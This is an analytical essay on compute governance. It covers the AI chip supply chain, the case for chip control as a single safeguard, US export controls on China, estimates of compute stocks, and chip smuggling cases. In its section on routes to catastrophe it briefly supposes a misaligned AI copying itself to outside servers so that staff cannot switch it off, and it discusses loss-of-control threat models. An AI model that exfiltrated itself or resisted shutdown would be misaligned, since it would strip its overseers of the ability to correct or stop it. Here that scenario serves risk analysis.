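# Control of AI chips and data centers as a single safeguard against every AI catastrophe

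## The idea and the chip supply chain it rests on

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. "Compute" means computing power and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Companies that train the most capable AI models use tens of thousands of specialized chips at a time, and the supply chain for those chips depends on a handful of firms that do steps no one else can. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and other governments fund chip factories or researchers' access to computing. Some writers on AI risk want to go further and use control of chips as a safeguard against AI catastrophe in general.

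In its strongest form the argument is short:

1. Every route to an AI catastrophe requires a large number of advanced chips.
2. So few firms can make advanced chips that whoever controls those firms controls the supply.
3. Therefore one control, on the supply of chips, can limit every route at once.

Controlling AI chips and data centers is attractive because nobody has to agree in advance on which route to catastrophe is the dangerous one. People who fear a runaway AI and people who fear a terrorist with a capable chatbot want different rules for AI companies, but both could support this control.

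Three routes to catastrophe matter here. The first is a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. For example, a model used inside a company might copy itself to outside servers so that the staff cannot switch it off. The second is misuse by people, such as a terrorist group getting a model to help it design a pathogen. The third is a race between states or developers. Two governments might skip safety tests because each fears the other will build a decisive system first, and one might eventually bomb the other's data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists nearly the same dangers, which it calls loss of control, misuse and war. It adds a fourth, the lock-in of a harmful regime such as a stable global dictatorship.

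Each kind of catastrophe depends on chips in a different way. A misaligned system has to come out of a large training run, and it then needs chips to run on, with more copies needing more chips. States in a race compete largely in computing power, so a limit on chips could work like a limit on missiles, with each side counting what the other has. Terrorists are harder to stop this way, because someone else has already used the many chips needed to train their model, and they may need few themselves.

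Barnett and Scher come close to treating control of AI chips and data centers as a single safeguard against every AI catastrophe. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery to halt advanced AI development on demand. They rate a world that has one and uses it as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war, but give it only a middling rating for lock-in. They based these ratings on judgment, not measurement. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) supplied most of the premises for such plans but stopped well short of calling compute governance a single safeguard, writing that it "is not the whole story of AI governance".

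### From design to data center

The second premise is a claim about industry, and one can check it step by step.

A chip begins as a design. Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and pays others to make them, controls over 80% of the market for AI accelerators (chips built for AI work), according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a note to investors from the bank MUFG. Google is the large exception to this reliance on Nvidia. *Who owns the world's compute?*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the world's stock of AI chips, estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's compute runs on its own design, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists six designers covered by its sales data: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon.

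Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* gives sales of €32.7 billion and 535 systems, and EUV machines account for only part of both. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, ASML cannot quickly make more EUV machines because it depends on specialist suppliers such as Zeiss and Trumpf. Sastry and colleagues note that some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without EUV, at a considerable loss of efficiency.

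The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) dominates chip fabrication, though its share depends on how the market is defined. In the second quarter of 2026 it took a record 72.5% of the pure-play foundry market, the business of making chips to other firms' designs, according to TrendForce figures reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research firm IDC, expects a 44% share for 2026 on a wider count that includes companies making their own chips. Both totals include many ordinary chips. TSMC's share of the most advanced chips matters more for AI, and *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts it at roughly 90%.

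An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. Three firms make nearly all of this memory. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026. SK Hynix had 64% a year earlier, so the order among the three is unsettled, but the number of firms is not growing. According to CNAS, the memory industry had more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s, and repeated gluts bankrupted most of them.

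Packaging joins processor and memory into one unit. This step also depends largely on TSMC, since nearly every major AI chip uses its CoWoS process (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate). Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its CoWoS capacity target to 125,000 wafers a month.

Assemblers then build the packaged chips into servers. A dominant company is hardest to identify at this step. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that vendors such as Nvidia record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be an assembler. A vendor's accounts may therefore show who bought a chip without showing who will run it. This is inconvenient for statisticians and a bigger problem for anyone trying to keep track of chips.

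The servers end up in data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent almost all the computing power they use.

The second premise holds up fairly well. One firm is close to indispensable at each of three steps (EUV lithography, advanced fabrication and packaging), and three firms are similarly important at a fourth, memory. But these firms are in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and no single government controls them all, so their position can be used to control the chip supply only if several governments agree to act together.

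### Why chips and not data, algorithms or models

Having few suppliers is of little use to a regulator unless chips are harder to hide and copy than software. Sastry and colleagues argue that they are, and they attribute four properties to compute.

Large AI computing clusters are detectable because they use a lot of electricity and need permits, power lines and cooling equipment. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 1.9 gigawatts, as much as roughly 1.5 million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Sastry and colleagues list several limits to detection: a builder might put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, most large data centers hold general-purpose machines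 rather than an AI supercomputer, and a satellite photograph of a building does not show which model is running in it.

Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. A chip's output is also finite, so capacity taken by one user is unavailable to others. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. Its supply is also concentrated, as the market shares on the previous pages show.

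The other ingredients of AI do badly on the same tests. Once somebody has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. A trained model can also be copied, because it is a file of numbers called weights. Its owner can release it or a thief can steal it, and each copy works as well as the first. Nobody can copy a cluster of 20,000 chips this way. Talent is even harder to regulate, because skill is hard to measure and researchers have civil liberties.

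Sastry and colleagues derive three powers from the four properties. The first is to see who is building what, for instance through an international registry of chips or through reports from cloud companies on customers who run very large jobs. The second is to allocate computing power, steering it toward some projects and away from others or changing the overall pace of progress. The third is to enforce rules. Chipmakers could limit how fast chips exchange data, so that a buyer cannot join thousands of them into a training cluster, or a large training run could require approval from several parties, so that none could start it alone. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these would be desirable, and they say that some still need fundamental research. They also warn about centralized power. This concern is relevant to Barnett and Scher's middling mark for lock-in,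 since a body able to ration the world's chips would itself be very powerful.

### Training, inference and the arithmetic

Developers use chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its weights over an enormous quantity of data, and training one frontier model concentrates computing in one project for weeks or months. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or do a task. Each copy needs far less computing, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate, but popular services run many copies. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI's compute in 2025 went about half to research and training and half to inference.

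Most proposals target training, and Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for this. Individual copies of a model run on so little hardware that no regulator could find them all, and thieves or hostile states may be running some. A small deployment can also do great harm if its output can spread, as the design for a pathogen can. It is therefore better to act during training, which still needs a building full of chips. This is a sound argument for controlling training, but it also implies that hardware control is much weaker once the weights are released or stolen.

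The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP (floating-point operations; one FLOP is one operation). To get it, multiply four numbers:

chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds = FLOP

Each chip in the cluster of 20,000 H100s can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose the run achieves 40% of that speed. If it lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, it uses 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million, or about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in roughly two weeks.

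Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU does about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, which makes a million of them 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a rough one, because real performance depends on the task. (The number format matters too: an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones.)

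Global AI computing power had reached around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The cluster in the worked example, which could do a 10^25 FLOP run in two weeks, is one thousandth of that stock. A control meant to prevent runs of that size would have to account for almost every large group of chips in the world, including chips that people already own.

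### Scarcity and the case against a single control

New chips are unusually scarce for now, and CNAS gives this as the reason to act now. Electricity was the usual constraint on AI companies in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 the constraint became the chips themselves. Since late 2025, TSMC has run its production lines for 3-nanometer chips, which include Nvidia's newest, near or above planned capacity, partly by postponing maintenance. In November 2025 its chief executive described its advanced capacity as "not enough, not enough, still not enough", with demand about three times what the company could make. A new factory takes two to four years to build, and customers have already booked the entire output of a planned Arizona plant on which construction had not started. Renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in spring 2026 than it had several years before, although chips normally become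 cheaper to rent as they age.

A refusal to sell chips hurts a buyer more when no other supplier is available. In March 2026, with sales of its H200 chip to China stalled by regulatory uncertainty, Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to a newer chip for American customers. Capacity used for one buyer is unavailable to others, and CNAS concludes that this scarcity gives the United States more leverage and more reason to decide who gets the chips. The shortage has lasted beyond the spring. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive saw no sign in October that demand for AI was slowing, and that the company was building about 20 factories around the world.

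Those factories also limit the point, because the shortage will end. TSMC expects supply to catch up with demand in 2027, while the head of SK Hynix thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. High prices also make smuggling more profitable. And the leverage that CNAS describes would help American companies compete with China, which would speed up their AI development. Scarcity doesn't determine whether any government would use the same leverage to slow everyone, including its own companies.

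*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a comment from Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, rejects the idea of a lasting chokepoint, arguing that "any single point of control will be circumvented". It gives three reasons. Smugglers and middlemen in third countries get chips past the controls, and growing demand makes the trade more lucrative. Developers also get more out of the chips they have, which is how the Chinese company DeepSeek built a highly competitive model. Finally, the contest is shifting from who has the best model to who spreads useful AI through the economy fastest, and smaller models on less advanced chips will often be enough for that.

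The third reason concerns prosperity and has little to do with catastrophe. The first two are directly relevant, but they support a weaker claim than the slogan makes. Chatham House itself accepts that export controls limit the computing resources of Chinese companies. A control that rivals partly evade, with added expense and delay, may still be worth having in a race. It is worth much less against a pathogen, since a single evasion could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

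Chatham House proposes replacing the single control with three layers: thresholds on the compute used for training, limits on which queries people may run on a finished model and at what scale, and checks on who reaches frontier systems through the cloud. An adversary would have to get around all three at once. This is an odd alternative, since two of the three are forms of compute governance, and Sastry and colleagues propose similar measures to both. Chatham House argues that no single layer is enough, and Sastry and colleagues agree.

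### Three conditions

If one control is to suffice, three things have to be true.

To work as the only safeguard, control of AI chips must bind every dangerous actor. Export rules bind only foreigners, and at most some of them. They don't restrict the five American developers that together used about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates. A misaligned system is at least as likely to come from one of those developers as from anywhere else. Rules on new sales also don't affect chips already in place. By the estimate in MUFG's note, China held about 15% of the world's AI computing power and the United States held 75%.

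This safeguard also depends on harm continuing to require a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues point out that better algorithms and chips make any given capability cheaper each year, and that some specialized models can be dangerous without needing much compute. A compute threshold that covers every dangerous model today may miss some later, and lowering it would cover more and more harmless users.

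Control of the supply must also last. Huawei and Cambricon already design AI chips in China. By Counterpoint Research's count, the Chinese memory maker CXMT went from 4% to 10% of the world market for ordinary memory in the year to mid-2026, though it is not yet among the makers of high-bandwidth memory. Every refusal to sell gives such firms another customer. The governments that hold the chokepoints must stay willing to use them too, and their record is poor. According to Chatham House, the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's worldwide rule on chip exports in May 2025 and then relaxed the controls on Nvidia's H200, while Congress pushed to tighten them.

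## US export controls on China, 2022 to 2026

The United States is the only government that has used control of AI chips on a large scale for years. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes this as the biggest shift in decades in US policy on exporting technology to China. The US government wanted to protect national security and preserve an American lead in AI. The controls are therefore a good test of hardware control in a race between states, but a much poorer test of what it can do about misaligned systems or misuse.

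### The rules and the chips made to fit them

The October 2022 rule set limits on a chip's arithmetic speed and on the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, which Chinese companies had bought freely, exceeded both. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, which were roughly as fast at arithmetic as the A100 and H100 but had slower links that kept them just within the limits. In October 2023 the government set a far stricter limit on arithmetic speed. It also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, a combination that suits inference better than training.

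ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 analysis in a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, estimates Nvidia's legal sales to China as follows. The A100 figure is the least certain.

| Chip | Period of sale | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
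| H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Legal sales of computing power to China grew while the rules tightened. China bought about 62,000 H100-equivalents in the two years before the controls and about 155,000 in the one year under the first rule. This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because demand for AI chips rose sharply in the same period. China would have bought more chips without the controls, but nobody can count how many more.

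In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule extended the license requirement to the whole world. In May 2025, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, data centers in countries such as Singapore could buy advanced chips without a license and rent them to Chinese companies. The replacement rule restricts this practice.

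The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House panel on China, objected. According to *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* in Tom's Hardware, he argued that the H20 was better than anything Chinese factories could make, especially in memory, and that Tencent had reportedly used H20s to train a large model. He proposed an export limit that would stay just ahead of China's own abilities as they changed.

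### 879,000 approvals and very few deliveries

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25%. The Institute for Progress calculates in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and outperforms any chip that Chinese companies can make. Trump said the sales would keep American firms ahead by cutting demand for Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped refusing such licenses by default and began to decide case by case. Esposito and Sergi (2026) list the conditions in *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*: a third party had to test the chips in the United States, shipments to China could not exceed half of US sales, and each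 shipment carried a 25% tariff.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records on 19 November 2026. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested. It approved 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, although the Pentagon lists both as Chinese military companies.

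Few of these chips reached China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that none had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the approved chips would have added nearly a third to ChinaTalk's April estimate of all the computing power available to China. Some analysts had expected H200s to supply more than half of what China would gain in 2026. They did not, partly because of Beijing. Esposito and Sergi write that the Chinese government reportedly intended to allow H200 purchases only in exceptional circumstances. The House figure therefore shows how far Washington was willing to relax the control, but it is a poor measure of how much compute China gained.

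### Chips now, machines later

A ban on chip sales takes effect almost at once, but it only affects new purchases, and a president can undo it in a day. Controls on chipmaking machines act more slowly. A factory uses a lithography machine for years, so blocking the sale of one reduces chip output for years, and a sale that gets through increases output for just as long.

Chinese firms legally bought $38 billion of chipmaking equipment from the five leading suppliers in 2024, 66% more than in 2022, according to a House investigation reported in Asia Financial's *China Bought $40bn Advanced Chip Tools Despite Curbs*. The US, Japanese and Dutch rules differed, so suppliers elsewhere could sell equipment that American ones could not. But ASML does not ship extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Epoch AI estimates that without them SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, cannot exceed the transistor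 density of a 5-nanometer-class process until at least the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

US controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect in December 2024, but their impact was delayed because Chinese firms had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory, enough for one to two million Huawei chips. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

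Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. If Washington strictly enforces controls on chips, smuggling and rental, the American advantage in 2027 doubles from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 it could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending mainly on how well Chinese chip factories do. Under a looser policy, it peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to 5 or 3 times by 2030. Chip sales largely decide the gap in 2027, but by 2030 strong Chinese production could reduce the advantage under strict controls to 5 times, the same as in the better of the two loose cases. A government that wants to control compute in the 2030s therefore has to control chipmaking machines now.

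### The AI Overwatch and MATCH Acts

Congress has bills on both. As of 4 December 2026 it had passed neither, but leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that day that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, had approved the measures, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. She expected the text of the package within days. Enactment looked likely because the measures had already survived the negotiations between the two chambers, when the White House usually lobbies for final changes, and because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

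The version of the AI Overwatch Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in January 2026 would have given both chambers of Congress 30 days to review and possibly block any license for advanced AI chips to foreign adversaries, as they do with arms sales. It would also have required the government to refuse licenses for chips more powerful than Nvidia's H200. Eastland describes the later text as a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, one generation beyond the H200, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both say that it also covers remote access to such chips. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House added the provisions on overseas data centers.

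The MATCH Act deals with machines. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes the version from April. It would restrict sales of deep ultraviolet lithography machines, the generation before extreme ultraviolet, and of advanced etching tools. It would also apply to whole companies, SMIC and Huawei among them, because a company can buy a tool for an old factory and later move it to an advanced one. Allies would have 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States would apply its own to foreign goods containing American technology. The version in the defense bill is milder on one point: companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, where the original would have forbidden it. (A third bill in the package concerns tracking chips after sale.)

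### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It attributed about a third of this computing power to Chinese-made chips, about a sixth to legal imports, and half to smuggled and rented chips. A separate estimate, based on the computing power that Chinese models would need, gave nearly the same total. *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) reports a later figure from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, of 4.6 million by the end of 2026.

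The gap has causes other than export controls. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026, against $102 billion for China's largest players. A country that spends seven times as much would have more chips under any rules. (Some of the Chinese restraint may itself come from having fewer chips to buy.)

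Chinese chips are gaining share in China's own market. In the first half of 2026 Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips there, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44% to 678,000, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei's chips are much weaker, however. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 and 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be under 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, quotes a lower estimate of 1% to 2% from the Institute for Progress, which compares Huawei with all US production.

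Memory limits Huawei more than processors do. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough in principle for tens of millions of Huawei processors a year. Many of those would be faulty. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a CNAS estimate that only 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometer chips work, against 90% at TSMC. But Epoch AI calculates that Chinese high-bandwidth memory will supply only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Half of the chips use a slower kind of memory, and the rest depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

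By then the bottleneck will have started to move from memory to processors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from about 3 times to 9 times, because Huawei's processors will still be limited by what SMIC can manufacture. Controls on chipmaking machines will then matter more than controls on memory. Software is a further handicap. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

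### Months of lead

The gap between Chinese and American AI models is much smaller than the gap between the two countries' chips. On dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to *China’s AI runs on American chips* by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and writes about AI risk. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead. Writing after the November rule, Ahmed (2026) puts the possible new gap at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The size of the gap also depends on the measure. In March 2026 the best Chinese model trailed by only 2.7% on Arena, a ranking by human preference, but a joint US and British assessment later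 found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models in cyber capabilities.

80,000 Hours compares the six-and-a-half-month lead with a US advantage in computing power of roughly 16 times, much more than the 5 to 7 times estimated by counting all chips. Heffernan describes the 16 as a ratio of training compute, which would explain the difference. He also reports the Institute for Progress's estimate that a sixteenfold advantage would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese labs recover roughly half of that through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one.

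Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling corresponds to a little over three months. At that rate, Rhodium's strict scenario, which takes the ratio from 6 to 12, would delay Chinese models by about three months, and by less once Chinese labs had copied what they could. This estimate is crude because Rhodium's ratio counts all chips, not only those used for training, but it suggests that even a large success in denying chips would delay models only modestly.

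### Controls that bind the follower

The same figures support an objection to treating export controls as a safeguard against catastrophe. The developers exempt from the controls are ahead, so a dangerous capability will probably appear in their models first, and the controls would then restrict only the developers who reach it later.

The record so far points to risks from the United States, which leads in AI development. 80,000 Hours calls Anthropic's Claude Mythos the first AI model to raise serious national security concerns, and expects an equivalent from China within months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of the risks he named was losing control of AI systems, which export controls on China do not make less likely in US data centers.

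The usual reply is that a lead provides time. Rhodium attributes to Anthropic and many China hawks the position that if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept slowing down only if China slows too. Under the speed limit that Amodei proposes, a new frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor, and a government agency could extend the wait. If the United States had a lead of about 200 days and a 90-day wait set it back by the full 90 days, it would lose nearly half of that lead, and the next model would bring another wait.

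ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that an American slowdown would shrink the lead much less than that. Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American labs held back new models for an extra six months, Chinese labs would go about six months without new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on American labs' own computing power would give up part of the lead but probably not all of it. By the exchange rate above, losing half of their compute would set American developers back about three months. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with Beijing. Part of its reasoning is that China is short of chips, so export controls reduce how much of the lead the United States would lose by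 slowing down.

A lead over China gives American labs time to be cautious, but they still have to choose to use it that way. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Those labs are closer rivals to Anthropic than any Chinese company, and export controls do not slow them down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and mid-November. Two companies over a few weeks are thin evidence, but they suggest that competition among American labs can use up whatever extra time the controls provide.

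Another reply is that a government could apply the same control to its own companies. This would be easier in practice than controlling China, because five American firms own most of the world's AI chips and their data centers are not secret. But four years of export controls have not brought domestic limits much closer. The Gain AI Act, which Nvidia helped to keep out of the previous year's defense bill, would have sped up American companies by giving them priority for scarce chips. Neither the AI Overwatch Act nor the MATCH Act limits what an American developer may buy or train. Any domestic limit would also face the objection that the startup founder Brivael Le Pogam raised against Amodei's plan, that it does nothing to align the officials in control.

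The controls may do slightly more against misuse. Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights for anyone to download, while the best American models stay behind their makers' safeguards. Delaying Chinese labs by a few months therefore also delays when people who mean harm can get a model with a given capability and modify it freely. Defenders could use those months to patch software, for example.

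### China's own chips and the race

Opponents of the controls say they have made the race worse by leading China to do without American chips. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares them with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips seems to have sped up as the controls tightened. Beijing has reportedly told state-funded data centers to use only Chinese chips.

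Some of China's push for its own chips would have happened without the controls. China made chips a national priority in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015, years before the first AI chip rule. The H200 episode also counts against the idea that sales keep China dependent, since Beijing restricted purchases when Washington offered the chips. Four years of controls may have caused the distrust behind that decision, but in that case selling more chips now will not easily undo it. It seems likely that the controls strengthened China's wish for its own chips while the machine controls reduced its ability to make them. Epoch AI's numbers suggest that the loss of ability matters more through 2028.

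Scarcity also affected what Chinese developers worked on. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was running several AI races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines, partly because it lacked large-scale computing power and capital. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT, 2026) also reports that the restrictions pushed Chinese developers toward efficient models. This is a mixed result for using chip controls to slow AI development, because anyone can use a more efficient method once it is published.

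It is also unclear whether a wider US lead would be safe. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide that advantage. A government that expects to lose a decisive race has more reason to steal model weights or skip safety tests.

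In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, so the United States would stay comfortably ahead in a race. But a misaligned system needs a certain amount of compute, regardless of how much a rival country has. One year of Huawei's production at that level would come close to the world's total stock of AI computing power in May 2026, and US export licensing could not shut down the factories.

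## Smuggled chips and rented computing power

A government can control the firms that make AI chips and still lose track of the chips. Chinese companies get American computing power without a US license in two ways. One is diversion, or smuggling controlled chips to buyers or countries the rules forbid, which is a crime under US law. The other is remote access, or renting computing power in a data center abroad, which much of the industry considered legal until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimated in April that the two together made up half of all the computing power available to China. That share would matter to any plan that relies on controlling hardware, but the estimate is uncertain, and the smuggling part of it depends on a small number of cases.

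### Three cases

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into a smuggling network. A Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, the company, its owner and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and received more than $50 million from China to help pay for it. Prosecutors also charged two other men, but those charges are unproven.

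The $160 million covers attempted as well as completed deliveries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling from indictments and press reports. Based on the plea deal, it counts only 1,776 chips in this case as having reached China. At about $25,000 for an H100, the price in other cases it lists, $160 million would buy around 6,400 chips. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash.

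The Super Micro case is much larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with conspiring to send its servers to China. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that the indictment names neither it nor its chief executive. The $2.5 billion that press accounts usually give for the scheme is the total that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia paid for Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* gives an amount for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China.

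The true amount could be much higher, since the indictment alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction ended up in China. Epoch AI therefore assumes between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. The higher figure would be about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Prosecutors also say that the defendants set out thousands of non-working replica servers for an audit by the manufacturer, and later used some of them to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. If so, an inspector who only counted machines in the warehouse could have found nothing wrong.

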